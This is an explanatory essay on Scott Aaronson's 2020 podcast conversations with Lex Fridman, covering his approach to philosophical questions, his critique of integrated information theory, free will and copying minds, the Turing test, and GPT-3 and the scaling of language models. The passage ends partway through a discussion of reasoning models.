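# Scott Aaronson on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020: consciousness, the Turing test, GPT-3 and the limits of computation

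## The two conversations and Aaronson's way of approaching philosophical questions

Scott Aaronson is an American theoretical computer scientist who works on quantum computing and on computational complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory and other resources it takes to solve a problem. In 2020 he was a professor at the University of Texas at Austin and director of its Quantum Information Center, and had previously taught at MIT. He also wrote a popular blog, Shtetl-Optimized, and had created the Complexity Zoo, an online catalog of classes of computational problems.

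In 2020 Aaronson gave two long interviews to Lex Fridman, an AI researcher who hosts a podcast of conversations with scientists and engineers. Parts of both discuss whether a computer could be conscious, what it would mean for one to pass as human, how significant GPT-3 was (a text-generating system that OpenAI had just released), and whether there are things no computer can do. Aaronson came to these subjects as an outsider. He recalled that when journalists once asked him about a chatbot, he told them that he was a quantum computing person and they should ask someone else. About two years after the interviews, he took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

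### The two episodes

The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Scott Aaronson* (2020), episode 72, was recorded at MIT, came out on February 17 and runs for 94 minutes. In a blog post titled *My video interview with Lex Fridman at MIT about philosophy and quantum computing*, Aaronson advised readers to play it at one and a half times normal speed. According to the outline on the podcast's site, about the first 24 minutes cover the role of philosophy in science, and the next hour covers quantum computing. That hour includes the difficulty of shielding quantum hardware from noise, Google's recent demonstration that a 53-qubit device could outperform classical computers on an artificial task, the threat to encryption, and companies' inflated claims about quantum machine learning. Nearly everything in the episode that bears on minds comes in the opening 24 minutes.

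The second conversation, *Scott Aaronson* (2020), is episode 130 of the podcast. It came out on October 12 and runs for 117 minutes. They recorded it in Austin, on a covered patio in the rain. Aaronson mentions that the US election is two months away, which puts the recording in early September. According to the podcast's timestamps, they spend 37 minutes on computation and complexity and 32 on consciousness, including ten on the physicist Roger Penrose's theory of it. The discussion of the Turing test lasts under four minutes and that of GPT-3 between eight and nine, so Aaronson's 2020 remarks on language models are first impressions of a system that was a few months old.

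### Terms

A Turing machine is the minimal model of a computer that the mathematician Alan Turing described in the 1930s. It has a tape of symbols and can read a symbol, write a symbol, step left or right, change its internal state, or halt. With enough time and tape, it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. In episode 130 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, on complexity and consciousness, Aaronson sketched why such simple systems can match elaborate ones. If a programmer can use a simple language to write an interpreter that runs programs from a richer language, then the simple language can already express everything the richer one can.

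Aaronson treats the Church–Turing thesis as a claim about physics, namely that a Turing machine with the right input data can simulate any physical system to any desired precision. The thesis puts no limit on how long the simulation takes. Aaronson thought the evidence that our world satisfies it was "pretty strong". Logicians also use the name for a narrower claim about what a person can calculate by following rules.

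A machine passes the Turing test if people conversing with it in text cannot reliably tell it from a human. Turing proposed the test in 1950.

A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings, trained to predict the next piece of a text. It writes by predicting one piece, adding it to the text, and predicting again. GPT-3 was the most striking example in 2020.

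### Replacing an unanswerable question

Fridman opened episode 72 of his podcast, a conversation with Aaronson about quantum computing, by asking why computer scientists, mathematicians and physicists should care about philosophy. Aaronson replied that philosophy deals with the biggest questions anyone could ask, so the thing to explain is why anybody works on anything else. His explanation was that, since Galileo, people who took up narrower technical questions have found that they could make progress on them and often answer them. Sometimes the answers changed how everyone understood the big question behind them.

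Fridman then read out a method from Aaronson's writings. In it, Aaronson replaces a philosophical riddle Q that nobody can answer with a scientific or mathematical question Q′, which captures part of what people wanted to know when they asked Q. With luck, someone then solves Q′. The wording comes from Aaronson's long essay on free will, *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He expanded on it that year in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. The passage discussed in that interview, *Scott Aaronson on Philosophical Progress*, sets two conditions for a good Q′. An answer to Q′ should be hard to ignore in any later discussion of Q, and Q′ should be precise enough that people can see what progress would look like, including which experiments to run and which theorems to prove.

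These conditions are in tension, because the easiest way to make a question precise is to drop its obscure parts, which may be the parts people cared about.

Aaronson's leading example on the podcast was Turing. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", the 1950 paper that introduced the Turing test, Turing set aside the question of whether machines can think as too meaningless to discuss. He asked instead whether a computer could be programmed so that people could not tell it from a human. The new question does well on relevance, since anyone who denies that machines could think has to account for a machine that passes. It does less well on precision, because the result depends on how long the judges talk to the machine and how hard they try to catch it out.

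Gödel's work is the clearer example. Philosophers had argued for centuries about the limits of mathematical reasoning without agreeing on what would settle the question. Around 1900, logicians such as Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell began to write down formal systems, with fixed axioms and rules for deriving one statement from another. People could then ask a more precise question, which was whether a statement could be written in the language of such a system that provably could not be derived from its rules. In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that the answer is yes for any consistent system of this kind that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. For example, such a system cannot prove its own consistency. Here Q′ has a definite, permanent answer that any discussion of the limits of mathematics must now take into account. But the answer is about formal systems, and people still dispute whether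 the same limit applies to human mathematicians.

He approached free will the same way, asking how well anyone could in principle predict a person's behavior without destroying their brain.

### The 2011 essay

Fridman credited the catalog of such questions to an earlier essay, and Aaronson had told MIRI that most of that essay listed replacement questions on which his field had made headway. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) begins by complaining that philosophers had absorbed the theory of computability, which concerns what a computer can do given unlimited time, but had mostly ignored complexity theory, which concerns what it can do in a reasonable amount of time. For an input of size n, complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows polynomially, like n or n², but not if it grows like 2ⁿ.

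One of the essay's cases concerns a question that followed Gödel's theorem. In the 1920s David Hilbert hoped for a mechanical procedure that would decide the truth of any mathematical statement. In the 1930s Gödel, Alonzo Church and Turing showed that there is none. But in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel posed a smaller problem: given a statement, decide whether it has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer can do this by trying every string of that length, but there are about 2ⁿ of them, so even with a limit of 1,000 symbols the search would last until the universe had decayed into black holes and radiation. Gödel asked whether a far quicker method exists. If one did, he wrote, a machine could take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. In its modern form this is the P versus NP problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve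 every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mathematicians had fully answered one replacement question, but it led to another that was closer in some ways to what Hilbert had wanted and turned out to be much harder.

A simpler example, which MIRI also printed, concerns what it means to know something. In 2013 the largest known prime number was 2^57,885,161 − 1. Nobody could claim to know a larger one just by naming "the first prime after that", even though the phrase picks out exactly one number and a computer that tried the candidates in turn would be certain to reach it. Aaronson suggests that knowing something explicitly requires a procedure that generates it and provably runs in polynomial time. By that standard the record prime counts as known, but the next prime does not. The proposal is precise and fits how mathematicians talk when they ask for an "explicit construction".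 It is less convincing as an account of everyday knowledge, because people rarely have a provable bound on anything.

Aaronson wrote in the essay's introduction that complexity theory adds useful perspectives on the philosophical problems he discusses but does not "dissolve" any of them, and that it leaves some puzzles untouched and creates a few new ones. Some of this caution was missing from the version he first posted. In an update of August 11, 2011, he thanked readers for their feedback and said he had added a "note of humility".

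### What the replacement can miss

The obvious objection is that answering Q′ may leave Q unanswered. Fridman raised it when discussing free will. He suggested that the question about prediction might be "slightly detached" from the original, because people who wonder whether they are free also have in mind what it is like to choose. Aaronson did not dispute this. He said that many philosophical questions eventually lead back to the hard problem of consciousness, the problem of explaining why there is any subjective experience in a physical world. He also gave a reason why people talk around that problem. Democritus had described it around 400 BC in terms a modern reader would recognize, and it was not clear to Aaronson that there had been progress since, or what progress could consist of.

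Aaronson's replacement question for consciousness was whether anyone can build a machine with human-level or superhuman intelligence, and whether it can run on something completely different from a brain. He allowed that people might still argue about the hard problem if someone built one. But he claimed that in a world where AIs had matched or overtaken us, the whole discussion "would have a different character", even if the hard problem remained unsolved.

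That is probably right, but Gödel achieved a good deal more, because his theorem answers part of the old question. A debate can change merely because its examples have become vivid or because people have grown attached to the machines they talk to, and neither would explain why experience exists. Aaronson came close to conceding this in the second conversation. He told Fridman that a critic can reply to any scientific theory of consciousness that it describes only the mechanism and leaves out why there is anything it is like to be that mechanism. If critics can always make that reply, they can make it against any replacement question too, since a question that experiments can settle will be about mechanism. We can therefore expect the method to produce a better-informed argument about the hard problem, but not part of an answer.

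In the passage that MIRI quoted, Aaronson defends this approach by arguing that nothing better is available. Philosophers may still be debating how Q′ relates to Q centuries after someone solves Q′, and in the meantime further questions can address what Q′ missed. He called this "the closest thing to philosophical progress that there is". One example is the problem of induction, which asks why past regularities should be any guide to the future. Computer scientists have built formal models of learning in which simple hypotheses provably predict better than complicated ones. A skeptic can still ask what justifies the models' assumptions, but Aaronson counts the result as progress because the argument now starts from a more sophisticated place.

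This deals with the complaint that a replacement question leaves out part of the original, but not with the worry that it might capture none of it. Aaronson admits that this can happen. He said in episode 72 that scientists asked about free will or consciousness will steer toward recent research, ideally their own, and perhaps none of it is relevant to the question. Someone has to judge whether it is, and that is ordinary philosophical work that no theorem or experiment can replace. Turing did this work in a philosophy journal, *Mind*. Aaronson's examples are also the famous successes, so the method looks more dependable than it might if he had listed every attempt. Still, it is fair to test his own views on machine minds by asking what the precise question is in each case and how much of the original it keeps.

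### Aaronson at OpenAI

The same preference for answerable questions influenced how Aaronson came to work on AI. In *OpenAI!*, posted on June 17, 2022, Aaronson (2022) announced that he would go on leave from Austin the following week to spend a year at OpenAI working on the theoretical foundations of AI safety. He wrote that he did not know what complexity theory could contribute to getting an AI to do what people want. Readers had earlier asked in his blog's comment section what it would take to get him to work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Aaronson replied that the central thing would be an "actual potentially-answerable technical question", even a small one, on which he felt he had an unusual angle. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, saw the exchange. On AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, Aaronson similarly explained his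 earlier reluctance by saying that however important a problem is, scientists also need some way to make progress on it.

Aaronson's one-year leave to work at OpenAI grew to two years. In May 2024 he wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that it was due to end that summer. He had belonged to the Superalignment team, which Leike led with Ilya Sutskever. Both had resigned, and OpenAI was dividing the team among its other groups. Aaronson's best-known project at OpenAI was a method for watermarking the output of language models. It replaces the random element in a model's choice of words with a pattern generated from a secret key, so that anyone who holds the key can later recognize the text. He hoped to spend his remaining months moving it toward deployment.

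## Which systems are conscious, and whether a mind can be predicted or copied

### The pretty hard problem

On episode 130 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Aaronson offered a narrower replacement for the hard problem of consciousness, which is why there is any experience at all. His "pretty hard problem" is to determine which physical systems are conscious or, if consciousness comes in degrees, how conscious each one is. A solution would not explain why experience exists, but it would tell us whether a fetus is conscious and from which trimester, whether a dog or a frog is, and when we should regard an AI as conscious. Aaronson wanted a rule that works from a physical description of any system, such as how its parts connect, without exceptions for things people happen to like or dislike.

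Aaronson had coined the term "pretty hard problem" in May 2014, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*. He held there that no scientific theory could solve the hard problem, since we can imagine a world with all the same physical facts in which nobody experiences anything. He knew of no such argument against solving the pretty hard problem. He also complained about scientists who dismiss the hard problem as meaningless and then announce that their own theory is about to solve it.

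It is not obvious how to test an answer to the pretty hard problem. In his lecture slides *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, Aaronson (2019) pointed out that there is no independent "consciousness-meter" to check a theory's predictions. That leaves testing the theory on cases where people already agree about whether something is conscious, such as an awake adult and a rock.

### How phi works

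The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his collaborators developed integrated information theory (IIT), which directly attempts to solve the pretty hard problem. The theory assigns each system a number, phi (Φ), and equates a higher phi with more consciousness.

The version of phi Aaronson used treats a system as a set of components, with a rule for how their present states determine their next ones. Suppose the components are divided into two groups, A and B. The information flowing from A to B is how much B's next state varies, in bits, when A's inputs are set at random and B's are held at their current values. Adding the flow from B to A, measured the same way, gives the total for that division. Phi is the total for the weakest of all possible divisions.

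Suppose a system has two components, each holding one bit. If each component keeps its own value, no information passes between them and phi is zero. If they swap values at every step, one bit passes in each direction and phi is two. A machine with millions of parts still scores zero if it consists of two unconnected halves, however much goes on inside each. A high score therefore requires a system that can't be split into two weakly connected halves. Computer scientists call a network an expander if it has this property to a strong degree.

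A single component can never exchange much information with the rest, so Tononi corrects for very uneven splits by dividing each total by the size of the smaller group before picking the weakest split. A bigger practical obstacle is that 300 components can already be split in more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could check every split for a brain. Aaronson set these difficulties aside because he objected to the link between phi and consciousness.

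### The counterexample

Aaronson starts from IIT's own claim that a system is conscious if its phi is large, and more conscious the larger its phi. He describes a very simple system with an enormous phi. It takes a list of n numbers and evaluates the polynomial with those coefficients at n points. Every large group of outputs depends heavily on every large group of inputs, which is why engineers use this calculation in the error-correcting codes that let a DVD player cope with scratches. For a slightly modified version, he showed that phi equals half the system's information content. If n were around 10^14, which he thought existing computers could manage, phi would exceed any plausible upper bound for the human brain.

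Aaronson modified the system to calculate only half of the values and repeat each one. Intuitively this makes the system less integrated, but he needed the change because every division of the original tied for weakest and phi had no definite value. He took this as a sign that the definition was fragile.

A defender of IIT could object that real hardware does not connect every component to every other, so the phi of the actual circuit might be small. Aaronson replied that some expanders have only about three connections per component. Engineers could build one from XOR gates, which output 1 when exactly one of their two inputs is 1.

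The remaining premise is that such a device is not conscious. In an update to the post, Aaronson acknowledged that he was assuming as an axiom that humans have more consciousness than DVD players, whatever "consciousness" means. If so, a large phi is not sufficient for consciousness. He allowed that it might be necessary, or a decent rule of thumb for finding the brain regions that matter.

### Tononi's reply

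Within days, Tononi wrote a 14-page reply accepting that the device would be conscious. He added that it did not need to be an expander, because an ordinary flat grid of XOR gates would be conscious too.

In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson worked out how phi grows with the number of gates. Cutting a line of gates in two severs one connection, so phi stays small however long the line is. A square grid of n gates has sides of length √n, so a cut down the middle severs about √n connections, and phi grows at that rate. In an expander, phi can grow in proportion to n. For a million gates, phi is a few bits for the line, roughly a thousand for the grid and up to roughly a million for the expander. The grid's phi has no upper limit, so IIT implies that a large enough grid would be more conscious than a person, while a line of the same gates would have almost no consciousness.

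Tononi's main defense was that science often overturns common sense, as when people learned that the Earth goes around the Sun. Aaronson replied by imagining a thermometer that showed boiling water to be colder than ice. Nobody would take this as a discovery about heat, because part of what we mean by heat is whatever boiling water has more of than ice. We check a thermometer on such cases before we trust its reading for the Sun. Likewise, he argued, a theory of consciousness has to give the right answers for people and blank walls before anyone relies on it for a fetus, a coma patient or an AI.

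A reader named Adam McKenty found a weakness in the analogy. People can feel heat in all sorts of objects, but each of us observes consciousness directly only in ourselves. Someone who had only ever felt heat in an electric kettle might conclude that a frying pan could not be hot, since it has no cord or switch. Aaronson agreed, and said that heat should instead be compared to the observable correlates of consciousness, such as intelligence. A supporter of IIT can therefore say that the grid has experience without any of the outward signs. *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* (Ellia, Hendren and colleagues, 2021), which Tononi co-wrote, also warns against relying too heavily on behavioral, functional and neural correlates.

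Aaronson's argument about the cerebellum is a stronger objection to IIT. The cerebellum has some 69 billion neurons, against 16 billion in the cortex, but appears to be poorly integrated, and people who lose it remain conscious. Tononi counted this in IIT's favor. But it shows only that the cerebellum contributes little to the consciousness people can report, and the cerebellum might have a separate consciousness of its own. If Tononi may dismiss that possibility as implausible, Aaronson may dismiss the conscious grid for the same reason. If implausibility is not reason enough, the cerebellum is no evidence for IIT as a general theory.

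On the podcast, Fridman suggested claiming only that phi tracks consciousness in systems that evolved naturally on Earth. Aaronson answered that Tononi wanted the theory to cover aliens, computers and coma patients, and that this generality made it interesting. Fridman's version would avoid the counterexample, but it wouldn't apply to AI and would need some explanation of why a system's origin should matter.

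### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Since then, most of the scientific argument has been about brains rather than grids. In 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed a letter that called IIT pseudoscience. SelfAwarePatterns' *Integrated information theory as pseudoscience* (2023) describes a joint experiment by supporters of IIT and of global workspace theory, which treats consciousness as the sharing of information across the whole brain. The Cogitate Consortium, which ran the experiment, recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at images and published its full results in *Nature* in 2025. It did not find the sustained synchronization at the back of the cortex that IIT predicted, and it mostly failed to find the burst of activity that global workspace theory predicted when an image disappeared.

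These results count somewhat against both theories, but they do not affect Aaronson's objection, since no experiment on human brains can show whether a grid of gates is conscious. Some philosophers consider that objection decisive and now examine whether integrated information theory is sound in other respects. Pruss (2024), in *Integrated Information Theory doesn't seem to get integrated information right*, accepts the counterexamples and also doubts that phi measures integration correctly. If he is right, someone could still propose a better measure and equate that with consciousness, but it would also have to avoid Aaronson's counterexamples.

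Although IIT implies that the grid is conscious, Tononi and Koch (2014) write in *Consciousness* that digital computers would experience next to nothing, even if they behaved just as people do and ran faithful simulations of the human brain. In IIT, consciousness depends on a system's physical wiring, regardless of how intelligent its program is.

### The giant lookup table

Fridman's view on the podcast was that emulating consciousness is as good as being conscious, so behavior settles whether a system is conscious. Aaronson said it was almost a tautology that a machine that passed the Turing test would be emulating consciousness. On Fridman's view, such a machine would therefore be conscious by definition, but that only rephrases the original question of whether an emulation of consciousness has to be conscious.

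As a hard case, Aaronson described a machine that stores a reply to every possible conversation and passes the Turing test by looking up whatever the other person has said so far. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27^1,000, or about 10^1431, possible texts of 1,000 characters. Even a table of all 56-character texts would have roughly as many entries as there are atoms in the observable universe, about 10^80. Fridman compared the machine to the Chinese room, philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language. Aaronson pointed out that Searle's man at least carries out a computation, whereas the table only retrieves an entry.

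Anyone who thinks emulation is enough for consciousness has to call the table conscious. Most people would probably refuse, and they would then have to accept that a machine's inner workings matter as well as its replies. However, the example is less relevant to machines that somebody could build. The table cannot exist, so any real machine that converses well has to work out its replies from far less stored information. Good conversation could therefore be evidence of the right kind of inner process, even if it does not amount to consciousness.

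Aaronson's 2014 reply to Tononi fits this reading. He listed Microsoft Word among the things he was sure are not conscious, but added that a Word macro that passed the Turing test "conceivably would be". The science fiction author Ted Chiang has since used Word to make the opposite point. In *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*, Toohey (2026) reports Chiang's observation that a language model can write a dialogue between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan without bringing two conscious people into being, and that the "helpful AI chatbot" is just as fictional a character. That is a good reason not to trust what the character says about its feelings, but it does not settle whether the system that produces the character has any, since an actor who plays Caesar is conscious even though the character is not.

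Fridman then amended his proposal, suggesting that an emulation is conscious as long as its workings are a mystery to the people who inspect it. Aaronson asked, "full of mystery to whom?" Under this definition, an alien who understood the machine would have to call it unconscious while humans called it conscious. Fridman accepted this, but Aaronson did not, because if consciousness means anything, the conscious entity itself experiences it, and he does not need anyone else to tell him that he is conscious. Fridman's proposal would also imply that people will stop being conscious once neuroscientists fully understand the brain.

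### The prediction in the sealed envelope

Aaronson said that his 2013 essay on free will had explored the related idea that some aspects of a brain might be unpredictable in principle. This idea, he said, did not make consciousness depend on the observer.

In episode 72 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Aaronson said predictability mattered more to him than the usual debate about determinism. Philosophers often imagine a demon that knows the complete state of the universe and can calculate everything a person will do. He said this did not trouble him much, since he had never met such a demon. But a machine that scanned his brain and then wrote every paper he would ever write would threaten his sense of free will "in a much more visceral way". In episode 130 he imagined the machine sealing its predictions in an envelope until the person had acted, so that nobody could set out to prove them wrong.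 If the predictions were reliably right, he said, he might still feel conscious but would no longer feel free.

Perfectly predicting a person may be impossible, because whether a neuron fires depends on ion channels, tiny pores in its membrane that open and close partly at random. This randomness comes from heat, and ultimately from quantum events among molecules, and a chaotic system can amplify such small events into large effects. Aaronson considered this fairly uncontroversial, but he also thought that randomness alone does little to support free will. If a machine listed the probability of everything a person might do, and the person then did exactly a tenth of the things it gave a 10 percent chance, that seemed to him about as bad as being predicted with certainty.

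His argument therefore rests on whether anyone could learn enough about a living brain to calculate those probabilities. Measuring a quantum state generally changes it, and the no-cloning theorem rules out perfectly copying an unknown one. If neurons work like digital switches, and the molecular detail beneath them is irrelevant noise, tiny robots could read the state of each neuron and copy or predict the person. But if the molecular detail matters, a sufficiently accurate scan might have to destroy or fundamentally alter the brain. Anyone trying to predict the person would then face what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which they could not even assign reliable probabilities.

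If the second possibility is right, brains differ in principle from today's computers. Engineers design chips to treat each voltage as 0 or 1 despite small fluctuations, so anyone with access can copy a chip's memory exactly. But someone could build a machine whose thinking depends on noisy hardware that nobody can copy, so Aaronson did not claim that the idea separates brains from all possible computers. His position is much more modest than Roger Penrose's view that the brain uses physics no computer could simulate.

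Nobody knows which possibility is correct, and much depends on how good a copy has to be. Aaronson raised the case of a duplicate that nobody else can tell from the original. The original insists that his consciousness has not moved into the duplicate, and Aaronson asked why anyone should believe him. Physics might guarantee that the duplicate is imperfect, but we would still not know whether the imperfection matters.

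### Copying and the value of a mind

Aaronson returned to copying in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk he gave in early 2024, after language models had become widely used and while he was on leave at OpenAI. He asked what would remain special about people if AI came to match them at every task. He never wanted to frame an AI's poem or picture, because he could get a thousand equally good ones by refreshing the page. Anyone can rewind an AI and get a different work, so it never commits to one. He also asked what it would mean to murder an AI when copies of it sit on many servers, and whether a printout of it in a closet would make a difference. Because people get only one chance, he suggested training AIs to protect minds that nobody can copy or back up.

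By this time Aaronson had narrowed the idea, saying we "all but know" that neurons are the right level for explaining cognition. Quantum detail could therefore matter only for personal identity and conceivably for consciousness and free will. Unpredictability alone would also fail as a criterion for consciousness under the test he had applied to IIT, since a thunderstorm is unpredictable and nobody thinks it is conscious. In the comments he therefore tied value to intelligent behavior that is inseparable from hardware nobody can copy. A digital AI that takes random numbers from a lava lamp would not qualify, because it would behave much the same without the lamp.

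A commenter called Signer objected that if a person stays the same person after losing a few neurons, an approximate copy should also count as the same person. Aaronson replied with the example of a Stradivarius violin, supposing that no one alive can make a new one that sounds like it. A scratch would not ruin the violin, so a thing can survive small changes even if it is impossible to copy. This shows that his position is not contradictory, but we value a Stradivarius for its sound, and nobody has shown what the uncopyable details of a brain contribute. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, commented under Aaronson's *My podcast with Dan Faggella* that she found it odd to link human specialness to unpredictability. Her reaction is understandable, because people usually value their choices for the reasons behind them, and good reasons often make a choice easier to predict.

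Near the end of the talk, Aaronson imagined that unknown quantum states left over from the Big Bang give people their free will and sentience. He said that nobody can refute this idea for humans, but anyone can refute it for a digital AI. The difference is real, but it rules out only one possible source of sentience in AIs, and the fact that nobody can refute the idea for humans is not evidence that it is true of them. The talk supports treating irreplaceable minds with care more strongly than it supports the view that copyable minds feel nothing.

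Belrose (2026), in *AIs are not people*, draws the stronger conclusion that AI can never be conscious, however intelligent it becomes, because anyone can copy, reset and repeat it, whereas living things change irreversibly. It is hard to see why being copyable would rule out consciousness, since people would not lose consciousness if someone invented a perfect brain copier tomorrow. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, more cautiously argue that the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely, without dismissing artificial consciousness outright. The consciousness researcher Steve Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default*, finds confident statements on either side dubious, both "of course AI is not conscious" and "your AI is probably already conscious".

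Aaronson has not said whether language models are conscious either. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, posted in September 2026, Aaronson (2026) wrote that consciousness and subjective experience "of course remain extremely mysterious", and acknowledged that even Penrose might turn out to be right about them.

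## The Turing test, GPT-3 and how far language models could go

### Eugene Goostman and ELIZA

In June 2014, news outlets reported that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It posed as a 13-year-old boy who was not fluent in English. According to Slate (2014), 30 judges at Reading University chatted by text with a mix of people and programs, and 10 of them thought Goostman was human after five minutes.

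The claim relied on a prediction in Turing's 1950 paper that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. The program fooled ten of 30 judges, or 33 percent, just over the 30 percent this implies. But Turing meant the figure as a forecast, not a definition of passing. Thirty judges are also too few for a precise estimate, since a program that fooled anywhere from 20 to 50 percent of people in the long run could easily produce the same result.

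On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Aaronson called this way of reading Turing "legalistic" and said he had preferred to try the program himself. In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, he opened by asking whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger. Goostman replied that it couldn't choose right now and changed the subject. Aaronson saw no significant advance over ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that simulated a therapist, mostly by turning people's own statements back on them. People poured their hearts out to ELIZA, even though it was only a few hundred lines of code.

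A fixed pass mark for the Turing test means little, because the result depends on the character the program plays as well as on how hard the judges try. People expect a therapist to answer with questions, and they forgive a foreign child for misunderstanding.

A better experiment makes the judge choose between a program and a person. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had participants chat with both for five minutes and then pick the human. Participants picked ELIZA 23 percent of the time. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular kind of person. They picked GPT-4o, which had no such instructions, 21 percent of the time. GPT-4o could have answered the Everest question easily, so its low score reflects its manner more than its intelligence. Language models can now pass a five-minute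 test with ordinary judges, but experts with hours to question them would be harder to fool.

### GPT-3 in 2020

Aaronson told Fridman that GPT-3, unlike Goostman, was clearly a major advance over ELIZA. He thought it still failed the Turing test, and noted that OpenAI had been fairly careful in its claims. He said it could write a passable poem on a given topic in a given poet's style, often better than he could have. He was fairly sure that its essays would earn at least a B-minus in most high school or even college classes. He had wondered for a while why nobody trained a chatbot on the entire web, but a few years earlier he would have been surprised to hear that such a system would exist by 2020.

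Aaronson also said that GPT-3 struggled with basic arithmetic, balancing parentheses, and word problems about where things are in space. He found the trouble with arithmetic ironic, since computers are supposed to be best at it. He attributed these failures to GPT-3 having no way to detect when it should stop predicting text and switch to exact logical reasoning.

Fridman objected that prediction was only how OpenAI had trained the system, and that human thought might rest on something just as simple. Aaronson agreed that it might, and said that if GPT-3 raised a deep philosophical question, it was whether people do anything besides fill in what comes next.

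Fridman then asked whether GPT-5, 6 or 7, built by "this exact same process", might do something that humans couldn't distinguish from reasoning. Aaronson said that nobody knew the limits. He said GPT-3 was basically GPT-2 with a larger network, more training time and more text, and it was noticeably better. He guessed that returns to this kind of scaling had to diminish at some point ("It can't be that simple, can it?"), but he wished he had more to base the guess on.

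Aaronson also guessed that the human brain combines prediction with other mechanisms, such as visual reasoning, which it calls on when needed, as a program calls subroutines. AI developers might therefore want to add other forms of reasoning. His guess about scaling is independent of this one, because larger models could keep improving even if brains work quite differently from them.

### The 2022 debate with Steven Pinker

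Two years later, Aaronson defended language models against people who thought they lacked such mechanisms. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) is an exchange with Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard. Pinker separated the scientific question of whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does from the engineering question of whether enlarging such models is the way to build better AI.

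On the scientific question, he pointed out that GPT-3 needed half a trillion words of training text, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children speak fairly well after three years. Children also need social contact to learn a language, and their baby talk is nothing like the output of a half-trained GPT. GPT-3 extrapolates text, while people use language mainly to express and perceive intentions.

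Pinker doubted that larger models would avoid GPT-3's blunders, because they would still have no model of the world. He also considered "artificial general intelligence" a meaningless goal. He defined intelligence roughly as the ability to use information to achieve a goal in an environment, so there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He thought engineers would build "better and better gadgets", but that no system would be able to solve every problem.

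Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence, but he thought almost anyone would call an AI superintelligent if it said whatever Albert Einstein would have said while thinking a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. If the brain is a kind of computer, simulating Einstein's neurons would be one way to build this AI. Whether anyone can do it is then an engineering question, and Aaronson said nobody knew the answer.

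Pinker replied that Einstein was not exceptional in many areas, including world politics. He argued that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster barely helps, and that scientists also have to wait for experiments. In the comments, Aaronson answered that his example already assumed Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through the possible theories before adding the speed. He was right, but waiting for experiments would still limit how much faster science as a whole could go. This limit matters less in mathematics, where proofs don't require experiments.

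The debate also led Aaronson to examine his own record. *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) quotes his comment that he had "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". The idea that human-level AI would emerge once computers matched the brain's processing power had struck him as one of the stupidest he had ever heard. He had assumed that researchers might need centuries or millennia to work out how to use that power.

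Pinker has not changed his mind. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". The next month, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) wrote again about intelligence and the difference between AI safety and AI doom.

### Did returns to scale diminish?

In one sense, the returns from more computing power were already diminishing before Aaronson made his guess. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the computing power used to train it. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore removes about 11 percent of the remaining error, which is a smaller reduction each time.

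The steady decline in prediction error did not show what larger models would be able to do, because a small gain in accuracy can look like a new ability. If a system gets each step of a calculation right 99 percent of the time, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent accuracy per step, that rises to about 90 percent.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, shows how far prediction alone could take language models. In *GPT-4 gets a B on my quantum computing final exam!*, Aaronson reports that it scored 69 out of 100 when he graded its answers as he would a student's. As far as he knew, the exam had never been on the public internet. His teaching assistant suggested letting GPT-4 argue for a higher grade. Its reply conceded that one answer was wrong but requested partial credit for using the right approach.

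OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on a set of multiple-choice exams before and after using human feedback to train it as an assistant. The model's average score hardly changed, going from 73.7 percent to 74.0 percent, so the knowledge and skill those exams measure must have come mainly from predicting text. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement over GPT-3 came from scale and how much from better data or methods.

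### Written-out reasoning, reinforcement learning and tools

Other advances came from changes that Fridman's "exact same process" leaves out. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed a model eight worked examples with the solutions written out step by step. Its score on a set of grade-school math problems rose from about 18 percent to 57 percent, with no increase in size or further training. The model was still predicting text, but it could now use its own intermediate results.

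Developers then trained models to reason this way through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, such as correct answers. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its first such model, o1, solved 74 percent of the problems in a difficult high school mathematics competition with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o solved 12 percent. The two models may have differed in other ways, but OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time to reason.

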